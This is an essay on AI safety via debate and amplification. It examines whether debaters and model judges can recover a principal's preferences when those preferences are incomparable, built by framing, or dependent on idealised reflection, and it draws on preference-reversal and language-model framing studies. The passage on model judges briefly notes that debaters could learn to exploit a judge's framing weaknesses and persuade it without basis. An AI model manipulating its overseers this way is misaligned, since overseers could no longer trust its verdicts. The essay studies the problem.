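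Elson finds such counterexamples decisive but defends the vagueness view without the principle, arguing that the exchange rates between goods are vague. A hiring committee may stipulate that research counts for exactly a third of a candidate's merit, but it could just as well have chosen a slightly different fraction. If Katie's exchange rate between excitement and money is vague, it is indeterminate which holiday is better for her. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related objection that the test cannot distinguish real incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Others, such as Donald Regan, think there is always a ranking and people just don't know it.

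A debate that must name the better plan has a determinately correct answer only if Regan is right about the case. On the other views, the most accurate answer is that neither plan is determinately better. The vagueness view seems the most natural account of the daughter's situation, because she has clear views about many easy exchanges and none about the difficult ones. But which account is right matters little to the debate in practice unless the debaters can uncover a hidden ranking.

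Incomparability also weakens the 2018 result that perfect play finds the best destination, since that result assumes that the traveller can rank any two. Bob can still defeat the more expensive trip to Churchill by naming the cheaper one. But Alice can safely open with either the cheaper Churchill trip or Florida, since no other holiday is better than either. The debate rules out inferior options and returns one of the rest, but how the developers trained the debaters determines which one, not the traveller's preferences. Some theories of rational choice accept any option unless another is better, so this may be acceptable for a holiday, but it is harder to accept when the remaining options are the father's home and a care facility.

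### Winning by showing that a question cannot be decided

Irving and colleagues did not expect debate to answer every question. They propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are "too dissimilar to compare". To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska counters. Alice could counter his point by naming an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable with it.

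The rule is clearest in a board game. Suppose a debate can last only 100 moves, and Alice says the position will take longer to resolve. The debaters play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown she was wrong. The daughter has no such procedure, because only her own judgement can establish that two advantages are incomparable.

Taken literally, the rule would also excuse too many refusals, because in most real choices each option has some advantage of a different kind. Suppose that living at home would mean a serious fall every week, and that its only attraction was the view from the kitchen window. Alice could still say that safety and beauty are too dissimilar to compare. The daughter might agree in the abstract, but she would easily choose the facility. Similarly, the worst of Chang's sculptors is clearly less creative than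 Mozart, even though sculpture and music are as different as ever. A difference in kind is not enough to justify a refusal, because the comparison depends on how much of each good is at stake.

A stricter rule could use the small-improvement argument. A debater who claims that the choice cannot be decided would lose if the opponent did either of these things:

- produced a fact or an argument after which the judge preferred one plan, even when she heard the choice in the opposite wording as well;
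- made a small, undisputed improvement to one plan and showed that the judge now preferred it, since this would mean that the plans had been nearly tied and that she could pick either at little cost.

Under this rule, a debater who appeals to the kitchen view loses at once. So does one who calls 11 points against 10.8 undecidable, because a haircut would tip the balance. In the daughter's actual case, the haircut changes nothing, and the claim that the choice is undecidable succeeds. The condition about wording matters because the daughter may accept whichever description favours the plan under discussion. Irving and colleagues consider it a failure of debate if each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end, and they suggest measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion at different points. Here, persistent changes of mind would be evidence for the debater who says the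 daughter has no settled preference.

The stricter rule separates hard choices from easy ones and near-ties, but it shows only that neither debater could lead this judge to a ranking, not that no ranking exists. A tired judge, or one who dislikes responsibility, might say she prefers neither plan whatever Bob does. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance. They expect developers would notice if debaters did so constantly, but might not notice every case where a plea would have been right or wrong. Developers could mix in choices with clear answers, such as the weekly fall against the view, and count how often the plea succeeds there. They would find it harder to detect the opposite mistake, in which a debater persuades the judge to prefer one plan when she has no basis for preferring it.

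The rule also needs training data in which people could report hard choices, because otherwise the model that predicts the judge's verdicts cannot learn to recognise them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people who provide the preference data used to align AI systems generally have to favour one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. A model trained on such answers would usually pick a winner, so a debater who honestly admitted not knowing which option was better would usually lose.

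If the plea succeeds, the executor still has no instruction. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports Chang's proposal that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input, and objects that arbitrary picking is sometimes permissible. The objection seems right for Katie's holiday, but repeated picking is risky. Katie could permissibly swap Churchill for Florida, and later swap Florida for the trip to Churchill that costs 5 kronor more. Each swap looks acceptable, but she ends up with a worse version of what she started with. An executor that holds a separate debate for each action could likewise leave the father worse off, by swapping his carers for a place in the facility and then swapping that place for carers who come less often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome answers that a person may reverse such a choice if she repudiates the earlier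 one, but cannot sensibly endorse both at once. To apply this to the father, the judge in the later debate would have to know what the daughter had already chosen and whether she had changed her mind.

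## Preferences that are formed while the question is asked

Whether the daughter would say yes to both z₁ and z₂ depends on whether she has an answer before anybody asks. If she already knows how she weighs falls against independence, a clumsy question might confuse her, but clearer questions would get the same answer each time. Psychologists have found many cases where people seem to have no such answer and form one as they respond. This constructed preference depends on how the question is asked. Simon and colleagues (2008) observe that people are often unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones and change them while making a decision.

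### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The risky bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it.

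Somebody who prefers the safe bet should not ask less for it than for the risky one. But 127 of the students (73 per cent) asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. They had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they chose, and the ratings were just as high when their prices later contradicted the choice, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

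Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the experiment with real winnings and 14 students, who gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Six students always reversed in this way and five sometimes did. In an interview transcript, one student had chosen the safe bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the risky one at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. At his final prices, the experimenter could have sold him the risky bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and bought that back for 400, making a profit of 150 points each time they repeated the cycle.

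The researchers interviewed 11 of the students and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could drain their points. The other two refused, insisting their original answers reflected their true feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think pricing a bet and choosing between two bets lead people to process the same information differently. A person setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A person choosing has no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

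In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) describes a similar reversal in tradeoffs between lives and money. Respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives would presumably reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. By this measure, only 4 per cent favoured it. Slovic explains that people who choose tend to take the option that is better on the more important attribute, because this is easier than working out an exchange rate and easier to justify to themselves and others.

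A debate consists of justifications and ends in a choice, so it could strengthen this tendency. If safety seems more important than freedom to the daughter, a debate might favour the care facility, even if she would have said, when asked, that avoiding a fall was worth only a modest loss of freedom. Amplification might favour home if she first valued each benefit separately. The two methods could then give different answers with the same facts and the same person in charge, even though neither had malfunctioned.

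Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In Slovic's view, the research on preferences fits the third umpire best. If he is right, some of the daughter's verdicts cannot be mistaken the way a misread thermometer is, because she had no preference to report before she was asked.

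### Arbitrary starting points

Constructed preferences can be hard to detect, because a first answer shapes the ones that follow. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively random. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random device might make either answer binding. Those whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which was worth more to them even though they didn't know what either was worth in dollars.

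In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues made sure people knew what they were pricing by first playing a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. People first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

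Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact one. Someone might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine. If she is offered a bottle at $25, she has no firm reason to accept or refuse, but if she accepts, she will remember that choice and price a better wine above $25. Her prices will then rise with the quality of the wine, but a different starting number would have led to different prices.

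This makes it hard to test a judge by comparing her answers with one another. Suppose Alice, who argues for home, opens by asking the daughter whether she would accept six more falls a year to let her father stay there. Bob would have opened with one fall every two years. If the daughter has only a wide range in mind, the opening number may change her exchange rate between falls and home a lot. Afterwards she will still say that three falls are worse than two, and that a kitchen and a garden are worth more than a kitchen alone, so a debater who cross-examined her would find no contradiction.

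Moral judgements show related effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 and 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgements. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and some of their answers changed. Averaging over many judges would remove random changes of that sort, but it would not remove an order effect, because a given order pushes everyone's judgements in the same direction.

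### Whether people discover their preferences

The economist Charles Plott interpreted inconsistent answers more hopefully. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, a student who contradicts himself about a bet does have preferences about it, but his early answers reflect them poorly because he is inexperienced.

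Slovic recounts that Plott and David Grether set out in 1979 to discredit the psychologists' work on preference reversals as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott raised the incentives, allowed answers of indifference and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Later, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994 eliminated the reversals in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

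These results show that people can learn to answer consistently. They are weaker evidence that people learn what they preferred all along, since a trader who loses money by being inconsistent can become consistent by changing either her choice or her price. Ariely and colleagues also found that experience with a good did not reduce the influence of the arbitrary starting number. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the assumption behind the hypothesis. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* quotes his remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational entity inside "an error-prone psychological shell".

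Even if Plott is right about traders, the daughter lacks the conditions his hypothesis requires. She will probably arrange her father's care only once, and she won't be able to learn from what happens afterwards how many falls his independence was worth.

Still, some preferences exist before the question is asked. Nearly all of Ariely's students agreed on which of the two computer accessories was worth more. Joanna Demaree-Cotton examined the experiments on moral framing and found that most moral judgements do not change with the framing. Slovic himself applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A debate about whether the traveller likes warm weather is therefore less likely to create the preference it is meant to identify. But people are most likely to want a capable adviser for the unfamiliar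 and complex choices.

### A debate over the disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die, and under B there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Most people in this group chose B.

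Both programmes save 200 people on average. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call a person risk averse if she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble that is at least as good on average, and risk seeking if she takes a gamble that is no better on average than the sure outcome. Most of the students were risk averse about survivors and risk seeking about deaths, although the number of survivors determines the number of deaths.

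Suppose a health minister must choose between two programmes, A and B, and judges a debate about them. Alice defends A and says it will save 200 people. Bob, who defends B, answers that 400 people will die under A. Alice replies that B will probably save nobody. Bob ends by saying that B offers a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, while A makes 400 deaths certain.

Every statement here is true, and the minister can derive each by subtraction from facts she already has, so neither debater has told her anything new about the disease. The central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, does not help, because neither debater has lied. If the minister responds as the students did, she will lean towards A after Alice speaks and towards B after Bob speaks, and the last speaker will win. The experiment doesn't prove that she would, because Tversky and Kahneman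 gave the two versions to different people, and somebody who has heard both may think about the choice differently.

A misleading description is easier to deal with in a factual debate. Suppose the minister asks whether most patients who take a drug survive. Alice says yes and adds, truthfully, that the drug doubles a patient's chance of survival. Bob replies that it raises the chance from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, which corrects the false belief Alice gave the minister. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish a debater for a statement that the opponent exposes as misleading, even if the debate leaves the original question unanswered. The minister can apply this rule because she can compare what Alice led her to believe with what is true.

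In the disease debate, it is harder to say what false belief "200 people will be saved" has produced. The minister may have taken it to mean at least 200, a factual misunderstanding that Bob's mention of 400 deaths would clear up. But if she understood the numbers and felt differently about survivors than about deaths, Bob has no error to expose. She could accuse the debaters of choosing the descriptions that suited their sides, but then she would have to punish both.

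### Showing the judge both descriptions

An honest debater might do better by explaining the effect itself. Irving and Askell expect that debaters could point out biases that may mislead the judge. Alice could tell the minister that people tend to prefer A when they hear about survivors and B when they hear about deaths, and then set the two descriptions side by side. Once the minister knows that the wording is influencing her, she is harder to manipulate and may want to think again.

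She would still have to choose between saving some people for certain and giving all 600 a one-in-three chance. If her first reaction was to choose A under one description and B under the other, she has learned that her reactions conflict, but not which one she should keep. Bob can say that the count of survivors made her too cautious, and Alice can say that the count of deaths made her reckless. Each of them would be assuming the attitude to risk that the debate was supposed to establish.

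Arithmetic does not decide the matter either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes testing whether debates about gambles reduce bias, but warns that a simple gamble may be a poor test because a calculation could prove the answer and leave the dishonest debater with nothing to say. Here the two programmes have the same expected number of survivors, so a minister who counted only that could pick either. If she also cared about other things, such as guaranteeing that somebody survives or giving everyone the same chance, she would need a view about how much they matter.

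Explaining the framing effect may also reduce it less than one would hope. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study included a version of the disease problem and encouraged some participants to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the framing effects, even among philosophers. Debate could still do better, because a debater would put the opposite description directly in front of the judge. Researchers could test this with an experiment that Irving and colleagues suggest, which takes a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to bias and measures how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

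The experiment could show that debate makes answers less dependent on wording. If, after debate, half of the ministers chose A under either wording and half chose B, the framing effect would be gone, but the ministers would still disagree about risk.

### When each statement changes the judge's mind

A minister who leaned towards A, then B, then A, then B would still be changing her mind at the end, so the disease debate would fail the convergence test that Irving and colleagues propose. The debaters have already used up the facts, so more statements would not help. The result would still be useful to the developers, who could conclude that her last answer depended on when the debate stopped and decline to train on it.

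A judge who does settle may still have an arbitrary preference, which is harder to detect. The experiments on arbitrary starting points suggest that an early answer can become a precedent for later ones. The minister might decide on A after Alice's opening and interpret everything afterwards in light of that decision. Her opinion would then be stable, but she might have settled just as firmly on B if Bob had spoken first. The test could even cause her to commit herself, because it asks for her view after the opening statement.

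Researchers could check for this by giving two groups of similar judges the same debate with the speaking order reversed, and by leaving some judges unquestioned until the end. The possible results would have different meanings:

| Alice speaks first | Bob speaks first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges settle on A | Judges settle on A | These descriptions do not sway them, or a new fact has decided the matter |
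| Judges keep changing their minds | Judges keep changing their minds | The debate has failed the convergence test |
| Judges settle on A | Judges settle on B | The first description has formed the preference |
| Judges settle on B | Judges settle on A | The last description has formed the preference |

If the researchers looked at one debate at a time, they would see a failure only in the second row. Even the first row doesn't guarantee a settled preference, since judges might respond differently to a description that nobody tried.

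Irving and colleagues list several remedies in case speaking order matters. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or the judge could hear two debates, with the debaters swapping places, and decide who did better overall. Another remedy borrows from Go, where the second player receives extra points to offset the advantage of moving first. These are sensible ways to make the game fair to the debaters. But a minister whose opinion depended entirely on speaking order would have no basis for a verdict once neither debater benefited from it.

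### Models that stand in for the judge

Irving and colleagues propose replacing the human judge in most debates with a model, and checking that model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates. A model that matched the person perfectly would also reproduce the person's framing effects. If the model were more easily swayed than the person, debaters trained against it could learn to exploit that added weakness.

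Recent measurements suggest that language models are easily swayed. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents about 24,000 scenarios that each require a choice between two options, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. The researchers first recorded which option a model chose, then retold the scenario or the options to favour the other one while trying to keep the facts the same. The retellings emphasised different values, stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or used more vivid language. For comparison, the researchers measured how often a plain paraphrase changed the decision.

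| Change to the scenario | Decisions that flipped, across three models | Flips from a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Different values emphasised | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Short-term or long-term view | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid language | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Vivid language changed no more decisions than ordinary rewording did, but emphasising different values changed roughly twice as many. The effect of emphasis bears most directly on debates about tradeoffs, because the debaters would emphasise different values. If neutral rewording changes about a fifth of a model's verdicts, a single verdict on a close case is weak evidence even of what the model "prefers".

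The three models in the main experiment, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, have only seven or eight billion parameters and are old by current standards, although Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed models. Some of the retellings also arguably change more than the framing. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader could reasonably object that the second phrase leaves out the harm, in which case an opposing debater would have something to correct.

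Hwang and colleagues tried several existing remedies, including prompt instructions, and found that these made the models more sensitive to framing. Their own method changes the model's internal activity by strengthening a direction they associate with the model's stable values and removing directions that respond to time frame and vividness. This reduced the number of flips in all the models and framings they tested.

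Greater stability of this kind would be a clear improvement for factual disputes if the model also stayed accurate, but it could hide the fact that the daughter's preferences are unsettled. A stabilised model might pick the care facility under every wording, while she would waver between the plans. The verdict would be stable because of the model's own values, and the debaters would learn to satisfy those.

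## Defining the right answer as what the principal would conclude on reflection

A defender of debate can accept that people's answers depend on wording and still hold that the daughter's question has a correct answer. She is tired now, knows little about care facilities and has thought about the choice for a few evenings. On this view, the correct answer is the one she would reach after long reflection, fully informed and free of her biases. A debater could then be right or wrong about which plan she should choose, even if she had no preference when the debate began. If she said yes to both z₁ and z₂, at least one of her answers would be a mistake.

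### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers call the end point of such thinking reflective equilibrium, a term associated with John Rawls. A person reaches it by adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose the daughter believes that adults should decide for themselves what risks to run, but also that she was right to take away her father's car keys last year. She might resolve the conflict by noticing that his driving endangered other people, whereas a fall in his own kitchen would endanger only him. She would then hold a more exact principle, that adults should decide for themselves what risks to run when they endanger only themselves, and it would support letting him stay at home if he wants to.

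Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest defining alignment by the answers people would give on reflection. They hope to capture a combination of quick, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation, without replacing intuition with calculation.

They draw on psychology to question whether such answers are well defined for real people. Moral judgements come from a messy combination of many brain areas, and reasoning is only one influence among several, so it is unclear what would remain without a person's biases and other limitations. They also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing at reflective equilibrium, and some uncertainty about values to persist there. They think an AI system can still be aligned when reflection gives no single answer, if it recognises its uncertainty and chooses actions that work however that uncertainty is resolved.

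### Splitting the care question

Nobody can give the daughter unlimited time, so a developer would have to approximate her reflection. Irving and Askell present debate as one way to do this, and amplification is a more direct attempt. In the version Irving and colleagues describe, two trained models do the human's part of the work. A Questioner splits the question into subquestions, and a Checker combines the answers.

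For the question "Should my father stay at home?", the first split might look like this:

| Subquestion | Facts needed | Value judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many more falls a year would he have at home? | His balance, his medicines, the layout of the house | Almost none |
| How bad would a typical fall be for him? | Likely injuries and recovery times | How to compare pain, fear and weeks indoors |
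| How much would he lose with his kitchen? | How often he cooks and for whom | Whether being able to cook matters if he seldom does |
| How hard would the arrangement be on his daughter? | Travel, night calls, hours of help | How much her rest should count |

Amplification suits the question in the first row because the Questioner can split it into questions about his medicines or the stairs, whose answers somebody could check. In the other rows, a value judgement remains however finely the Questioner splits the question. A copy of the system that compares a week of pain with a week indoors has an easier task than the daughter, but it is still comparing two different harms.

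The Checker has to make further value judgements when it combines the answers. Suppose it learns that staying at home would mean one more fall a year, that a typical fall would be bad, that losing the kitchen would be a serious loss and that the burden on the daughter would be moderate. It still has to decide which plan is better. The Questioner could split this step too, perhaps by asking whether a sprained wrist is worse than a month without cooking. That would produce smaller tradeoffs, but no amount of splitting would make the question purely factual.

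The choice of subquestions also affects the final answer. If the Questioner never asks about the daughter's rest, that answer will give it no weight, even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

### Whether short judgements add up to a long reflection

When Alice and Bob counted primes, every small check had a right answer and addition was the correct way to combine the results, but neither is true of the daughter's values.

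The small judgements may not share a scale. A copy that hears only about falls may call one fall a year "serious" because it is comparing that with a year without any, while a copy that hears only about the kitchen may call its loss "serious" because it is thinking of a man who cooks every day. The Checker cannot tell whether both copies mean the same amount by "serious". Asking for numbers may not help, since the numbers people give can depend on arbitrary starting points.

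A realization late in a long reflection can also change how a person weighs everything else. In her third week of thinking, the daughter might remember that her father refused to repaint the kitchen after her mother died. She might conclude that his attachment to the house has little to do with cooking, and then reconsider every earlier judgement. Copies of her that each worked briefly on one piece of the question would all start with the standards she had on the first day.

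A developer could let one copy write down the discovery and pass it to the others. That would transmit the conclusion, though perhaps not the memories that made it convincing. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. Their theoretical result still holds for such a judge, but they suspect real people would make more errors working this way.

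Even if these problems were solved, amplification would aim at what a very large team of copies of the daughter would conclude together. That team is one idealisation of her, an improved version whose answer is supposed to count as correct. The daughter thinking alone for a year is another. If the two disagree, someone has to decide which one defines the correct answer.

### Different routes to different conclusions

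The car keys example shows how one person could reach two equilibria. The daughter could distinguish risks to others from risks to her father. Or she might recall that she took the keys mainly because she feared for him, keep that judgement, and weaken the principle so that adults decide for themselves unless they are in serious danger. Both resolutions are coherent, but the second would support the facility. A scientist who has to choose between a simple theory and a stubborn observation can often run another experiment, but the daughter has no independent way to measure how much her principle should count against her judgement.

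The order in which she hears things could matter too. She might first talk to a friend whose mother lay all night on the floor with a broken hip, or to a man who stopped seeing his friends after moving into a facility. She would hear both stories, but she might interpret the second in light of the first. If so, an idealised daughter with all the information could prefer either plan, depending on which story she heard first.

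The principal could let her present views determine which way of reflecting counts. But she may have no settled view about that either, and her present view could be a poor one. For example, somebody under the influence of a domineering relative might sincerely want to reflect only in his company. If the right procedure is instead the one she would choose after reflecting, the definition is circular. Requiring a procedure that she would endorse after going through it isn't enough either, because she would also endorse successful indoctrination afterward.

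Defenders can reasonably reply that different routes may converge after enough reflection, and that some vagueness is tolerable. The daughter could also proceed in small steps. She has good reason to trust her judgment more after a night's sleep and a conversation with her father's doctor, and she could choose the next step then. This avoids having to describe an all-knowing daughter in advance. It works best for the early steps, which remove obvious problems such as exhaustion. Later steps may require choices on which she is divided, such as how far to let sympathy override principle.

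### The authority of an ideal adviser

Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed version of her would want for her. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that this approach produces too many ideal selves to give a determinate answer about what the actual person ought to do. He raises this as a problem for subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on her own attitudes, but thinks subjectivists can solve it.

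Related objections date from the 1990s. David Sobel questioned whether one adviser could fully appreciate all the lives open to a person, because knowing one life from the inside may interfere with appreciating another. To compare the plans with full knowledge, for example, the father would have to know what five years in the facility were like, and also what five years at home were like for a man who had never left. Connie Rosati questioned whether a fully informed version of a person, who might have a very different character, would have any authority over the actual person.

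The daughter's worry raises the same issue. One of her open questions was how to weigh her father's wish to stay against her wish to stop worrying. A version of her with unlimited time and perfect knowledge would not lie awake listening for the phone, and might consider the worry trivial. The usual fix is to ask what this ideal daughter would want for the actual one, who does worry. This helps, but the ideal daughter still has to decide how much weight to give a feeling she no longer has.

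### The inner rational agent

Economists face the same difficulty when they want to satisfy people's preferences but people choose inconsistently. Many try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, which is called preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent forms its preferences.

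In an experiment with coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and said at what prices they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. This difference seems irrational, since students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but it doesn't establish whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

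Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but otherwise resembles an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take food that is displayed prominently. They ask whether SuperReasoner's chance of choosing cream cake would be independent of its position on the counter. Nothing in the description guarantees that it would. Better reasoning would keep him from miscounting the calories, but it might not tell him how much the pleasure of cake is worth, and his answer to that could still depend on what caught his attention.

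One proposal they discuss addresses a problem much like the executor's. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) would estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, remove both effects mathematically, and use the corrected preferences to choose. The method gives a definite answer because it assumes that expected utility theory, a theory of rational choice, is right for the patient. An executor could make a similar correction for the daughter, but would have to assume that her strong reaction to losing the front door was a bias and not part of what she values.

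*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification does not need an inner agent. It defends this by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that produced them. This answers the complaint about psychology, since nobody has to claim that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the daughter. But coherence alone would not identify her answer. The students, for example, could have become consistent by valuing the mug at either price.

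Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For example, energy companies sometimes sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is safe to assume they would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, but there is no equivalent ranking for the daughter's choice.

### Separating values from errors

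A developer cannot avoid these disputes just by collecting more data about the daughter, because data alone cannot reveal what she really values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows this using a model that describes a person by two hidden components. The reward function R scores each action by her values, and the planner p, which includes all her biases, turns those values into behaviour. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and tries to recover R.

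Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: let p be a planner that produces π whatever values it receives. Suppose the daughter chooses the facility. All of these descriptions fit:

| What she values | How she turns values into action |
|---|---|
| Safety more than independence | Sensibly |
| Independence more than safety | Badly, because vivid dangers mislead her |
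| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she valued |
| Exactly the actions that she takes | Perfectly, by always taking the action she values most |
| The opposite of what the first row implies | She acts as if her values were reversed |

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R. One short instruction is enough to generate π from any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The pairs in the third and fourth rows need only a description of π and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The last row adds two minus signs to the first, so it is almost exactly as simple, although it reverses everything she values.

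These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that describes any chosen pair in a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the description a sensible friend would give is more complex than the strange ones. That description has to include the size of every bias, such as how much more an arbitrary number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate than for wine.

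The observer in these theorems knows π completely. If the daughter's situation includes everything she has heard so far, π covers her answers to z₁ and z₂ in either order, and even what she would say after a year of thought. The observer would still need a reason to treat the answer after a year as her real preference and the others as errors. The claim that reflective answers deserve more trust is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about values or rationality that observation cannot supply.

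It is a good assumption, and most people share it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share many such assumptions. But in 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe the existing accounts of reflective equilibrium as underdefined and disputed.

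The result shows that a developer who defines the correct answer by a particular kind of reflection has added something to the data. The daughter may still have values, and advisers may still be able to learn about them by asking her.

### Where reasonable idealisations agree

The developer can rely less on any one assumption by considering many idealisations at once. They could include one long reflection and a team of copies, several orders of learning the facts, and different balances between principle and intuition. One plan would count as better for the daughter only if she preferred it under all of them. The economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a similar rule, which respects choices that stay the same across conditions and accepts whatever ambiguity remains. Infante and colleagues call that rule rather unhelpful, but it would give the daughter correct answers to several kinds of question:

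- She may reject a facility because she thinks that visitors can come only on Sundays. If that is false and nothing else counts against the place, every informed version of her would reconsider.
- She may face a lopsided tradeoff, such as a serious fall every week against a pleasant view. No reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to choose the view.
- She may be responding to something that she would disown, such as a carer's foreign surname. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which the names on about 5,000 otherwise comparable résumés affected how often employers responded. Nobody knew which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people would agree that the names should not have mattered.

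In the last case, the principal would, on reflection, reject the surname as a reason but might not know which carer is best. A debate could still help by exposing the surname's influence.

The choice between letting the father keep his own kitchen and sparing him one more fall a year is different. If some reasonable ways of reflecting would lead the daughter to keep him at home and others would lead her to choose the facility, then "what she would conclude on reflection" does not pick out a plan. Whichever option a debate favored, its verdict could accurately predict where one of those ways of reflecting would lead her.

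Deciding which idealisations are reasonable also requires a value judgement. Nearly everyone would exclude indoctrination, but people may disagree about whether to include a year of religious study. If the developer allows only a few idealisations, more questions will have answers, but those answers will depend more on the developer's own views.

The developer could test a question by running amplification several times, varying the subquestions and the order of topics. If the runs lead to different plans, either the answer depends on those choices or at least one run has gone wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run would use the same model of the daughter's judgement to combine the answers, and that model could introduce the same bias each time.

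## Debate experiments with and without an answer key

Researchers who test debate usually ask questions whose answers they already know, so they rarely have to choose between idealisations of the judge. They mainly measure how often the judges' final answers match the answer key.

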